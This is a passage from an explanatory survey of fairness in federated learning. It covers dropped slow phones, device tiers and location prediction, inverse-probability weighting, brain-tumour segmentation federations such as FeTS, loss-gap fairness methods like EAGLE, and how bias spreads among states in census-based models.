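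| How the server handles slow phones | Perplexity, all phones | Perplexity, phones with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects only as many phones as it needs and waits for them | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 hours |
| Selects 30% extra and drops the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 hours |
| Accepts each update whenever it arrives | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 hours |

Dropping the slowest phones made training seven times as fast, but it worsened the score for the heaviest typists by about half. The slowest phones were often the ones with the most examples to process. A phone can therefore be dropped because its owner writes a lot, even if it is new and expensive.

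When the server waited for every phone, the heaviest typists were about 20 points better off than the average phone. Over-selection reduced that advantage to almost nothing by making the model worse for both, so an operator who looked only at the gap would have approved of it. Because the groups are defined by how much data each phone holds, this is a gap between clients, and the experiment does not show whether any social group did worse.

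The last row of the table shows asynchronous training, which Meta's engineers preferred. The server keeps a steady number of phones training and updates the model each time enough results have come in. This was as fast as over-selection and the most accurate for everyone. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024) studied longer delays in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*. They simulated phones that reported minutes, hours or days late, and found that standard methods, including an asynchronous one, learned poorly from the most delayed phones. Their two new algorithms were more accurate for late phones on three benchmark tasks.

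Other rules choose by speed from the start. Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, compared several rules on 50 simulated clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds. They measured how evenly each rule shared out the turns with Jain's index:

J = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / (N · Σᵢ sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the number of times client i was selected and N is the number of clients. The index is 1 if everyone gets the same number of turns. A rule that always takes the 20 fastest clients gives those clients 50 turns each and the other 30 none, so the index is (20 × 50)² / (50 × 20 × 50²), or 0.4. This is the score that the "greedy" rules got when clients' speeds stayed fixed. Picking at random scored about 0.97.

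Greedy selection was up to 25% faster. In some experiments it lost two or three percentage points of accuracy, and in others it was slightly more accurate than random selection. When the researchers redrew each client's speed at random in every round, the greedy rules' index rose to about 0.97 because a different 20 clients were fastest each time. Real phones probably fall in between, since network speeds change from night to night but an old processor is slow in every round.

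A compromise rule in the same comparison divides a client's speed score by one plus the number of times it has been chosen. A phone with a score of 200 that has been chosen three times drops to 50, so it ranks below a phone with a score of 60 that has never been chosen. With fixed speeds, this rule scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on Jain's index and was usually faster than random selection.

Such a rule may be hard to use on a real keyboard. The server has to remember how often it has chosen each phone, and Abdelmoniem and colleagues doubt that methods of this kind will be widely deployed, since the server should avoid information that identifies users. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that Google has limited control over which phones it samples, because a phone must first meet the charging and network conditions. Jain's index covers only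 the clients in the pool, so a server could score a perfect 1 even if every phone with too little memory were excluded.

### Models too big for the phone

Model size can also exclude phones, and not only the oldest ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that mid-range devices may lack the memory or processing power for complex models, and that servers frequently time out these devices or exclude them entirely.

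Recommendation systems make the problem worse because they store a row of numbers for every film, song or product, and the resulting tables are often too large for most people's devices. *Heterogeneous federated collaborative filtering using FAIR* (2023) proposes compressing the table to fit each device's memory, so that weaker phones train smaller versions and stronger phones train larger ones. This lets every device contribute, which is a clear gain for phones that would otherwise be excluded from training, but one would also want to know how good the resulting recommendations are for the owners of the weakest phones.

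Cheaper devices can also take part in training but contribute incomplete data. *Device-Tier Heterogeneity in Federated Health-Risk Scoring* (2026) deals with home health devices sold in several price tiers, which differ in what they can measure. Ordinary averaging assumes that all clients record the same things. The paper instead proposes averaging each of the model's weights only over the homes whose devices take the relevant measurement, so that homes without a sensor do not distort that part of the model. This does not supply the missing readings, so if poorer households tend to buy the basic device, the model will learn what the better sensors reveal mostly from richer households.

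In *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing*, Li, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) review 211 papers on tasks such as activity and health monitoring. They write that studies typically exclude clients with non-standard devices as outliers, and warn that this may produce biased models.

### From cheap phones to the people who own them

None of the phone studies discussed so far connects the kind of phone to the kind of data on it, so it is hard to tell whether excluding phones excludes anyone's way of life. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection for movement, using a mobile operator's records of 53,253 phones of 178 models in a European capital over two weeks in the summer of 2024.

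The phone models were sorted into three tiers by age, price and computing power. Low-tier phones were over four years old on average, cost about a sixth as much as high-tier ones and had about a quarter of their processing score. In the capital, 48.5% of the phones were high-tier and 22.1% low-tier. Across the country, according to a 2022 list, only 16.2% were high-tier and 40.6% low-tier. A system that works well for phones in the capital could shut out far more people elsewhere.

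People with high-tier phones also visited a wider variety of places and travelled further than people with cheaper phones. They hardly slowed down on Saturdays, whereas people with cheaper phones moved around considerably less at weekends than on weekdays. A model trained mostly on data from expensive phones will learn a busier weekly routine than many people have.

High-tier phones also generated more data per person, about 155 location points a day compared with 99 for low-tier phones. If phones in every tier were active on the same number of days, the low tier would supply about 16% of the points despite making up 22% of the phones. FedAvg weights clients by quantity of data, so this would reduce the low tier's influence beyond the effect of any exclusion.

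Zanella and colleagues estimated where each owner lived from the phone's location at night, and looked up how deprived the area was. Low-tier phones were more common in deprived neighbourhoods. The difference was statistically significant but very small. No two tiers were more than 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely separate distributions). Phone tier is therefore a poor proxy for poverty in this city, which weakens their claim that balancing phone tiers helps to include marginalised people. The link between phone tier and movement is much stronger.

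They then trained a model to predict a phone's next location, federating the training across three simulated silos. Each silo held data from many phones, as an operator's regional data centre might. To measure fairness, they calculated how much of the variation in prediction error a phone's tier could account for. The table compares five training methods.

| Training data and method | Median error | Gap between tiers, compared with the natural mix |
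|---|---|---|
| Natural mix of phones, FedAvg | 308 m | – |
| Low-tier phones excluded, FedAvg | 314 m | 16% larger |
| Equal proportions of each tier, FedAvg | 313 m | 34% smaller |
| Natural mix, FedProx | 299 m | 21% smaller |
| All data pooled in one place | 274 m | 7% larger |

Leaving out the cheap phones barely changed overall accuracy but widened the gap between tiers. Balancing the tiers shrank the gap by about a third but increased the median error by five metres. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages each silo's copy of the model from moving too far from the shared one, shrank the gap less, without requiring anyone to know which tier each phone belonged to.

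The pooled model had the lowest median error but a slightly larger gap than the federated baseline. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the unfairness comes mostly from the mixture of phones in the data, not from federation itself, so collecting all the data on one server would not have solved it.

The fairness figures are hard to interpret because they are relative changes. Zanella and colleagues do not publish the initial gap, so a 34% reduction could be large or trivial. With tens of thousands of phones, even tiny gaps are statistically significant. The researchers also do not give each tier's average error. Owners of expensive phones may well have had larger errors to begin with, because people who travel widely are harder to predict. In that case, the gap would be real but would not show that the model served poorer people worse.

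The study also covers only one wealthy capital for a fortnight, and no phones dropped out of the silos because of a flat battery or a slow connection. Because it looks at movement, it can't show whether people with cheap phones also type differently. That is plausible, since age, region and income all affect how people write, but it would need to be tested in a keyboard study.

### Counting the missing phones

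If an operator knows how likely each kind of phone is to contribute, it can correct for the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds that rarely do. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people respond. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, worked out how to do this for federated learning when phones can drop out at both enrolment and participation.

A phone's chance of contributing to a given round is the product of two probabilities:

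p = (chance of enrolment) × (chance of taking part, if enrolled)

Morishita's method, called FedIPW (for inverse-probability weighting), divides each phone's update by that phone's p before adding the updates up:

combined update = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ / pᵢ

The sum is over the phones that contributed, Δᵢ is phone i's update, and N is the number of phones in the whole population the model is meant to serve. A phone with a p of 0.05 contributes in one round out of 20, on average, and its update is multiplied by 20 when it does. Over many rounds, it has the same influence as a phone that contributes in every round.

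Which phones train the model depends on both their chance of enrolment and their chance of taking part in a round once enrolled. Suppose a keyboard has 1,000 users, 300 of whom have old phones. A new phone has a 0.8 chance of being enrolled, and an old one has a 0.2 chance. Once enrolled, a new phone has a 0.5 chance of taking part in a round, and an old one has a 0.25 chance.

| | New phones | Old phones | Old phones' share |
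|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Enrolled | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| Taking part in a typical round | 280 | 15 | 5.1% |
| Weighted to correct participation only | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| Weighted to correct enrolment and participation | 700 | 300 | 30% |

Without correction, owners of old phones make up 30% of users but have 5.1% of the influence on the model. An operator who corrects for participation gives each new phone in the round a weight of 2 and each old phone a weight of 4. The weighted round then matches the enrolled pool exactly, but old phones make up only 9.7% of that pool. Raising their influence to 30% requires weights of 2.5 for new phones and 20 for old ones.

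Most earlier research on this kind of bias, according to Morishita, dealt only with participation. He shows that such a correction leaves an error that more training cannot remove. For models of a mathematically convenient kind, the distance from the best possible result for the whole population is at most of the order of

V/(μR) + h₀e^(−cR) + ε²G²/μ

R is the number of rounds, and the first two terms shrink as R grows. The last term does not contain R, so more rounds do not shrink it. In that term, ε is the largest relative error in the weights, G measures how much the clients' data pull the model in different directions, and μ describes the shape of the problem. If all phones hold similar data, G is near zero and errors in the weights do no lasting damage. The damage grows with the square of G, so it matters a lot whether cheap phones hold different data from other phones.

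In Morishita's simulations, ordinary averaging produced a model that suited the selected phones. Correcting for participation brought the model only part of the way to the best one for everyone, while FedIPW brought it nearly all the way. The data were synthetic and the models very simple, which let him calculate the best model in advance. He has not tried FedIPW on a real keyboard.

A real operator would struggle to get the probabilities. To estimate the chance of enrolment, it needs to know about phones that never enrolled, with which it has usually had no contact. Morishita suggests estimating participation from information such as battery state, local time and how often a phone has taken part recently, but Abdelmoniem and colleagues think a privacy-conscious server should avoid this kind of record-keeping.

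Morishita offers a fallback that needs only totals. If the operator knows from sales figures or a census that 30% of its users have old phones, it can raise the weights of the old phones that did enrol until they make up 30% of the pool. In the invented example, this gives the same answer as the full method because the 60 enrolled old phones are assumed to resemble the 240 that are missing. In practice, the owners who enrol might be the ones who have home wifi and charge overnight, and counting them several times over would not teach the model how the others write. The full method relies on a similar assumption, that among phones that look the same in the operator's records, those that contribute hold data like those that do not.

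Large weights also make training erratic. In the example, 15 old phones represent 300 people in each round, so one phone with unusual data counts as 20. Privacy systems that cap each phone's influence would counteract such a weight.

Weighting cannot correct for phones that have no chance of enrolment. If the keyboard in the example refused all old phones, their 300 owners would send no updates to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. Morishita's method requires every relevant kind of client to have some chance of contributing, and a rule that demands 2 gigabytes of memory breaks that condition by excluding every phone with less. The only remedies are changes that let more phones enrol, such as a smaller model or a lower memory threshold. Google's new system should make it easier to lower the threshold, because the phone no longer does the training, but Daly and colleagues do not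 report whether Google has done so.

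## Hospital federations that weight members by size

Hospitals in a federation can usually take part in every round, unlike phones that are rarely plugged in. But FedAvg weights each member by its number of patients, so a large cancer centre can have a hundred times as much influence on the shared model as a small hospital whose patients may have different illnesses.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) project is a federation of this kind. Its software outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans, and doctors use such outlines to plan surgery and radiotherapy. Only about 3 people in 100,000 get the disease, so few hospitals see enough cases to train a reliable model alone. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites supplied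 231 cases that were already public, 49 trained the model on their own computers, and six held out 590 cases for testing.

The project also runs a competition in which teams propose ways to combine the hospitals' models. The organisers test the proposals by simulating a federation on one machine, using real scans grouped by the hospital they came from. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for the 2027 edition, which comes from 26 institutions with between 4 and 542 cases each. Nineteen of them have fewer than 50. Under FedAvg, the largest institution would have about 135 times the weight of the smallest, and those 19 together would have less than twice the weight of the largest.

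### Results at individual hospitals

The usual measure of an outline is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume inside the software's outline + volume inside the expert's)

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Two experts outlining the same brain tumour agree at about 0.83.

Before federated training began, a model trained on the 231 public cases had an average score of 0.66 at the participating sites. Pati and colleagues report that training across the federation raised the score by 27% for the actively growing part of the tumour, 33% for the core that surgeons remove, and 16% for the whole tumour. Six hospitals that took no part in training also benefited, with gains of 15%, 27% and 16%, though the comparison is with a model trained on very little data. An intermediate model trained with 35 sites was about as good as the final one, which was trained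 on more than twice as many cases.

One hospital, Site 48, scored far below the average throughout training. It had mislabelled some of its scans, and the organisers noticed only after training ended. Pati and colleagues think the errors did little damage to the shared model because the site had only 46 cases. The small weight that came with so few cases would also have limited the site's influence if its labels had been correct and its patients unusual. The low scores are poor evidence that the model served Site 48's patients badly, because the site measured the model against its own faulty labels.

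Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, give the most detailed comparison of hospitals. They sent 41 models to 32 institutions and tested them on 2,625 patients. The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but several scored clearly lower, mostly for the tumour core and the actively growing part of the tumour. Among the leading models, scores varied much more by hospital than by model.

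The developers of these 41 models had trained them on pooled data, so federated training did not cause the gaps. Missing training data from some hospitals did not explain them either, since the best model failed on some patients both at hospitals that had supplied training scans and at hospitals that had not. Zenk and colleagues could not say much more about the causes because they had little information on the patients or the scanners. For the same reason, these client gaps do not show whether the model served any social group worse. Some of the apparent failures were due to errors in the experts' outlines. One of the organisers checked 1,201 of the test cases by eye and found major errors in the outlines for 10.4% of them.

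The 2024 competition provides less evidence because the published scores are averages for each team, so a method could have won while doing badly at a small hospital. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 570 test patients from 12 institutions. The winner averaged between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the part of the tumour. Two entries from one team gave more weight to hospitals whose models resembled the average, and one of them finished second. Linardos and colleagues write that this weighting may improve overall accuracy but risks overlooking smaller institutions.

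The competition's 2022 results gave contradictory evidence about small hospitals. Several leading teams trained on only some of the hospitals in each round. Zenk and colleagues suggest that random selection may help because it gives small sites more influence, whereas large sites dominate when every site trains in every round. But the winning team selected the six largest hospitals, so small ones can have contributed little to its model. Speed counted for a third of the ranking in both years, and hospitals with many scans took longest to train. Some teams therefore left out large hospitals to save time, which is the opposite of the problem with slow phones.

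Most research on fairness between hospitals uses less realistic data than this. Taik and colleagues found that papers on even performance across clients mention healthcare as an application more often than any other, yet most of them test on standard small-image datasets split among simulated clients. Fewer than 10% of the 121 papers in their review used data from the relevant field. Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues (2022) built *FLamby*, a set of datasets and benchmarks for healthcare federations, as a more realistic alternative.

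### Hospitals that cannot join

To join the FeTS federation, a hospital needed suitable scans and approval from its ethics board. Its security staff then reviewed the project's software, and the organisers assessed the hospital's computers, found someone there to run the software and tested the network connection. The hospital had to process its scans in a standard way, and its neuroradiologists had to correct outlines drawn by existing software. Pati and colleagues call coordinating all this a "huge roadblock" for future studies unless automated tools can take over some of it.

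These demands are hardest for hospitals with few specialists to meet. The project also excluded any patient who lacked one of four kinds of MRI scan, so a hospital that could not afford to run all four routinely would have had few patients to contribute, however many it treated.

Delay could also keep a hospital's patients out of training. The organisers chose the six test sites because they expected to be late. Data from these sites were not used to train the model, but helped to show that it worked at hospitals outside the training group.

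Technical problems also affected testing. Zenk and colleagues needed several weeks, with repeated emails and video calls, to get their software working across the institutions. Even then, five institutions could run only some of the models, in several cases because their graphics processors were incompatible. The organisers therefore left four institutions out of the final ranking. If hospitals with older equipment also serve poorer patients, such a ranking will favour models that work for richer patients.

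Some African hospitals have taken part. Pati and colleagues include staff of hospitals in Ibadan, Lagos and Kano in Nigeria. The 2027 competition includes patients from sub-Saharan Africa, whose scans come from a public collection. They were included because hospitals shared their data, which federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary. By contrast, among the institutions that Zenk and colleagues list as sources of the 2022 training and validation scans, only Tata Memorial Center in India is outside North America and Europe.

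It is hard to say how many hospitals the requirements have shut out. Pati and colleagues' survey after the project found that 88% of sites had used a dedicated workstation, but it covered only sites that had succeeded in training. Measuring exclusion would require a survey of hospitals that tried and failed, or never tried because they had no one to do the work.

### One definition of the disease

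A hospital can also join a federation and find that the model does not address its patients' needs. This can happen if developers ignore regional differences in disease or medical practice when they formulate the problem.

A difference in how common a disease is can by itself make a model's alarms less reliable at one hospital than at another. Suppose a model detects 90% of the patients who have a tumour and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. At a specialist centre where 500 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. At a district hospital where 50 of 1,000 have one, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are right. The model makes errors at the same rates in both places, but doctors at the district hospital would be wrong to trust an alarm as much as doctors at the specialist centre do.

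Earlier editions of the FeTS competition concentrated on glioblastoma and left out tumours that did not brighten visibly when doctors injected a contrast dye. The 2027 edition adds meningioma, which is usually less dangerous but makes up over 40% of tumours that start in the central nervous system. A hospital that mostly treats meningioma would have gained little from the earlier models.

In the new edition, software must also distinguish glioma, the family of tumours that includes glioblastoma, from meningioma. Sixteen of the 26 institutions have only glioma cases and two have only meningioma, so a model trained at any one of these 18 cannot learn the difference. Training at a hospital with only glioma cases pushes a model towards always answering "glioma". Tang and colleagues warn that ordinary averaging would favour the majority and could produce a model that does badly at hospitals where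 the rarer type predominates. If 90% of all cases were glioma, a model that always answered "glioma" would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every patient at the two meningioma hospitals. The organisers will therefore average the accuracy for the two tumour types, which would give such a model 50%.

The definition of a correct answer can also vary by region. Most glioma patients are diagnosed by examining tissue, but the African patients are diagnosed from scans. Any mistakes in those diagnoses would enter both the training and test data. Practice in outlining tumours also differs. Zenk and colleagues say the boundary of the tumour core is partly subjective, and that the project's definition does not quite match ordinary clinical usage. Federated training needs one definition, so some hospitals have to accept a model that draws boundaries differently from their own doctors.

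### Why the average disfavours small members

Even if every hospital joins and agrees on the task, FedAvg can leave the small hospitals with a poor model. Taik and colleagues call this aggregation bias. In an invented example of how it arises, the model is a single number, x. The best value of x is 0 for hospitals with 90% of the patients and 1 for the others. The loss is the squared distance from the best value, so it is F₁ = x² for the large group and F₂ = (1 − x)² for the small one.

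FedAvg in effect looks for the x that gives the lowest average loss per patient. Two older remedies change the objective. One is the method of Li and colleagues described earlier, known as q-FFL, which raises each loss to a power. The other is agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which minimises the worst loss of any member. With pₖ as the share of patients in group k, the three objectives are:

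- FedAvg: minimise Σₖ pₖ Fₖ
- q-FFL: minimise Σₖ pₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1)
- Agnostic federated learning: minimise maxₖ Fₖ

With q = 1, the q-FFL objective is lowest where 0.9x³ = 0.1(1 − x)³. Then x / (1 − x) is the cube root of 1/9, or about 0.481, so x is about 0.325.

| Objective | Value of x | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
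| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.14 |
| Worst loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

FedAvg gives the small group a loss 81 times that of the large one. It is working correctly, because 0.10 is the value with the lowest average loss, and pooled training would find it too. Each remedy lowers the small group's loss but raises both the large group's loss and the average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect patients, since a slightly less accurate outline for nine patients may matter less than a dangerously wrong one for the tenth.

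### The objection to equal losses

Critics of these remedies object that pursuing equal losses can make some members worse off without helping anyone, an effect known as levelling down. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) develop this argument in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. Some hospitals have noisier scans or harder cases, so even the best possible model would have a high loss there. If every hospital must have the same loss, no hospital's loss can be lower than the lowest achievable at the hospital with the hardest data.

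Suppose the small group in the example has poor scanners, which add 0.25 to its loss at every value of x. Minimising the worst loss now moves x from 0.5 to 0.625, where both groups have a loss of 0.391. The large group's loss was 0.25, so it has risen by more than half because of a scanner fault that no value of x can correct.

The reply of Erraji and colleagues is to equalise something else. They define a member's loss gap as its loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could reach by training on its own data. The scanners' 0.25 appears in both figures and cancels out, so equal gaps bring x back to 0.5, with losses of 0.25 for the large group and 0.50 for the small one. Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty to the usual objective:

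minimise (average loss) + λ × (variance of the members' loss gaps)

A larger λ forces the gaps closer together. Another defence is that the levelling-down objection applies to changes that help nobody. In the original example, the small group's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.25, so the large group's sacrifice helps the small group.

Erraji and colleagues tested EAGLE on images of handwritten characters, divided very unevenly among ten simulated clients. Lower gaps are better, and a negative gap means that a client does better with the shared model than alone.

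| Method | Accuracy | Gap of the worst-off client | Gap of the best-off client | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.2% | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 69.2% | 0.104 | −0.464 | 0.032 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 68.7% | 0.152 | −0.477 | 0.037 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 68.7% | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 |
| EAGLE, λ = 5 | 65.0% | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 |

With λ = 1, EAGLE helped the worst-off client with little loss of accuracy. The gain is uncertain because the worst-off client's gap varied by more than 0.1 between runs for every method, and the difference from FedAvg is only 0.033. The comparison also favours EAGLE because it measures the quantity EAGLE was designed to even out. In this test q-FFL hardly differed from FedAvg, although it had evened out accuracy in Li and colleagues' own experiments.

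With λ = 5, EAGLE levelled down, as the worst-off and best-off clients both did worse than under FedAvg. The variance was no lower than with λ = 1. On another set of images, λ = 3 made the gaps nearly equal, but every client did worse than it would have by training alone, whereas every client had done better than alone under FedAvg.

Hospitals would face further difficulties with loss gaps. EAGLE requires a good estimate of how well each member could do alone, and a hospital with four cases cannot provide one. Such a hospital would probably train a bad model by itself, so its gap would look very favourable. EAGLE would then reduce its weight, which for member k is

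wₖ = 1 + (4λ / (K − 1)) Σⱼ (rₖ − rⱼ)

Here K is the number of members, rₖ is member k's gap, and the sum runs over the other members. If there are two hospitals, λ is 1, and the gaps are −0.3 for the small hospital and 0.1 for the large one, their weights are −0.6 and 2.6 respectively. The small hospital's negative weight means that training pushes the model to fit its patients worse, because the hospital has gained too much from joining. EAGLE later rescales the weights but keeps their signs.

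A more basic problem is that the method takes a hospital's poor equipment as given. Patients at a hospital with old scanners may get worse outlines than patients elsewhere, and the method would count this as fair if the loss gaps were equal. It may be reasonable not to help these patients by making the model worse for everyone else, but they still receive a worse service, and a better scanner would help them more than any choice of weights.

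The result also depends on what counts as one hospital. The largest institution in the 2022 competition was a group of nearby hospitals, which the organisers divided into seven for the final tests. Under FedAvg, this split does not change the group's total weight. Erraji and colleagues count every member equally, so under their objective the split would give the same patients seven times the starting weight.

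### A model for each hospital

Personalised models avoid the compromise by letting members keep different versions. In the example, the large group could use 0 and the small group 1, and both losses would be zero. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe a method called DBE, in which each client stores the part of the model that reflects what is particular to its own data, and all the clients train the rest together. Other methods group similar clients and train one model per group. Erraji and colleagues credit one of these, FOCUS, with being the first to question equal losses as the standard of fairness, but say that its guarantees require very strong assumptions about the data.

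There is little evidence from real hospitals. Zenk and colleagues conclude that outlining software may need adapting to each institution before hospitals use it widely. Only one of their 41 models adjusted itself to each new set of scans, by recalculating the averages it used to standardise them. It ranked ninth, but the ranking does not show whether it did better at the hospitals where the others performed poorly.

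In a related test, Pati and colleagues had each of the four largest sites in the federation, all with more than 200 cases, train its own model starting from the public one. The four models used together did about as well as the model that the whole federation had trained. Large hospitals may therefore need only a few partners of similar size, an option that small hospitals don't have.

A small hospital gains from its own model only if its patients differ enough from the rest to outweigh the error from training on few cases. Suppose that the small group's best value is 0.3 instead of 1. FedAvg then settles at 0.03, and the small group's loss is 0.27², or about 0.073. Suppose also that a hospital in that group estimates its own best value by averaging measurements from its patients, which scatter around that value with a variance of 1. With n patients, the expected loss of this estimate is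 1/n, which is 0.25 for four patients and 0.02 for 50. The hospital with four patients does better with the shared model, and the one with 50 does better with its own. The two options are equally good at about 14 patients. A real outlining model has to learn far more than one number, so the break-even point would be much higher, and most institutions in the 2027 competition have fewer than 50 cases.

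## How one party's bias reaches the others in US census data

Hospitals with few patients can do badly in a federation because FedAvg gives them little weight. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Chang and Shokri studied a different problem that could arise even if every member had the same weight. They asked whether a few members with biased data can make the shared model less fair for everyone else.

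The experiments used US census records divided among 51 parties, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, had public health insurance, or had a job. Each party had 1,000 people to train on and 2,000 to test on. Because the training sets were the same size, FedAvg weighted the parties equally, so large states could not dominate small ones.

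For each prediction, Chang and Shokri compared three kinds of training. In standalone training, each party built a model from its own 1,000 records. In pooled training, one model learned from all 51,000. In federated training, every party took part in every round and made one pass through its own data before the server averaged the results.

### Two ways to measure a gap between groups

The demographic-parity gap is the largest difference between any two groups in how often the model gives the favourable answer:

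demographic-parity gap = max over a, b of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

Ŷ is the model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable answer, and A is the person's group. The equalised-odds gap makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome, Y:

equalised-odds gap = max over a, b, y of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)|

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women earn over $50,000. A model predicts high earnings for 54 of the 60 high-earning men and 8 of the other 40, and for 28 of the 40 high-earning women and 6 of the other 60. It therefore predicts high earnings for 62% of men and 34% of women, so the demographic-parity gap is 0.28. Among high earners, it correctly predicts high earnings for 90% of men and 70% of women, a difference of 0.20. Among lower earners, it wrongly predicts high earnings for 20% of men and 10% of women, a difference of 0.10.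 The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the last two differences, 0.20.

A perfect model would have an equalised-odds gap of zero on this data, but its demographic-parity gap would still be 0.20, because a larger share of men than women have high earnings. A rise in the demographic-parity gap can therefore mean that a model has become better at reproducing an existing inequality.

### The results by task

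Chang and Shokri measured each gap on every party's own test data and averaged the 51 results, so the figures describe the gap within a typical state, not across the whole country.

| Prediction and groups compared | Demographic parity: alone | Pooled | FedAvg | Equalised odds: alone | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
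| Income, by race | 0.321 | 0.307 | 0.322 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.287 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Federated training raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% for income, from 68.3% to 70.9% for health insurance and from 75.9% to 82.3% for employment. Each result was within about half a percentage point of pooled training.

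For income, the extra accuracy came with wider gaps between men and women. For health insurance and employment, federation narrowed every gap. The largest improvement was in employment by race, where the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.374 to 0.237.

Chang and Shokri argue that federated training produces more bias than pooling the same data, so the algorithm itself must be the cause. Their table supports this for income, but the federated gaps were slightly narrower than the pooled ones for health insurance and almost identical for employment. Small differences on these two tasks mean little, because the pooled models used a step size a hundred times smaller than the federated models did.

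Even for income by sex, federation accounts for only part of the change. The demographic-parity gap grew by 0.050 between standalone and federated training, and pooling alone produced 0.036 of that. The remaining 0.014 is larger than the variation between repeated runs (0.008 for pooled training and 0.005 for federated). The equalised-odds gap was 0.021 larger with federated training than with pooled training, but this is less than the pooled model's variation between runs (0.030).

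The race figures for income are harder to interpret. Chang and Shokri compared nine racial groups within each state, and some states would have had only a few test subjects from the smallest groups. If a state has two high earners in some group and the model predicts a low income for both, the state's equalised-odds gap can be close to 1. The largest gap among nine groups will often come from chance errors like this, and averaging over states does not cancel them because gaps are never negative.

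Replacing FedAvg with another algorithm did not help much. Chang and Shokri tried five alternatives on the income task, and four gave nearly the same accuracy and fairness gaps as FedAvg. The fifth, Scaffold, had much smaller gaps but was only 69.5% accurate, which is worse than the models the states trained alone.

### How the bias spreads

Most states got a more biased income model by joining, as measured by the gap between men and women. States whose standalone models had the widest gaps tended to get a less biased model, while those with the narrowest gaps tended to get a more biased one.

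Some of this pattern arises because every state ends up with the same model, so the states that started with the widest gaps have the most room to improve. Estimates from 1,000 training records are also noisy, so a state whose gap was unusually wide by chance would appear to have improved.

A better test is to see what each state's update did to the others. In every round, Chang and Shokri recalculated the average without party i and measured the change in the gap, Δ, on party j's data. They then added up the changes over all rounds:

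influence of i on j = Σ over rounds of [Δ(average without i, j's data) − Δ(full average, j's data)]

A positive total means that party i's updates narrowed party j's gap. Throughout training, the more biased a party's standalone model was, the more its updates tended to widen the gap at other parties. The least biased parties' updates tended to narrow it. Local training at the least biased party narrowed the gap in its copy of the model, but averaging widened it again. At the most biased party, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it.

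Chang and Shokri then examined 1,792 weights to locate the bias in the model. Of these, 104 directly multiplied the input for a person's sex. Local training at biased parties enlarged these 104 weights, so sex had more effect on the prediction, while local training at the least biased party shrank them.

Suppose ten parties with equal amounts of data begin a round with a weight of 1.0 on sex. Two biased parties raise it to 3.0 and the other eight lower it to 0.8. The average is 1.24, so all ten start the next round with a model that relies on sex more than before, even though eight of them had reduced that weight. The bias enters during local training, and aggregation spreads it to every party.

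Chang and Shokri then changed the 104 weights by hand in the finished income model.

| Factor applied to the 104 weights | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.9% | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 1 (no change) | 78.5% | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Shrinking the weights removed about three-quarters of the equalised-odds gap and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Scaling other weights in the same layer hardly affected the gaps. These results are strong evidence of where the model stored its bias but weaker evidence of which party introduced it, because a large weight on sex would widen the gap regardless of how that weight arose.

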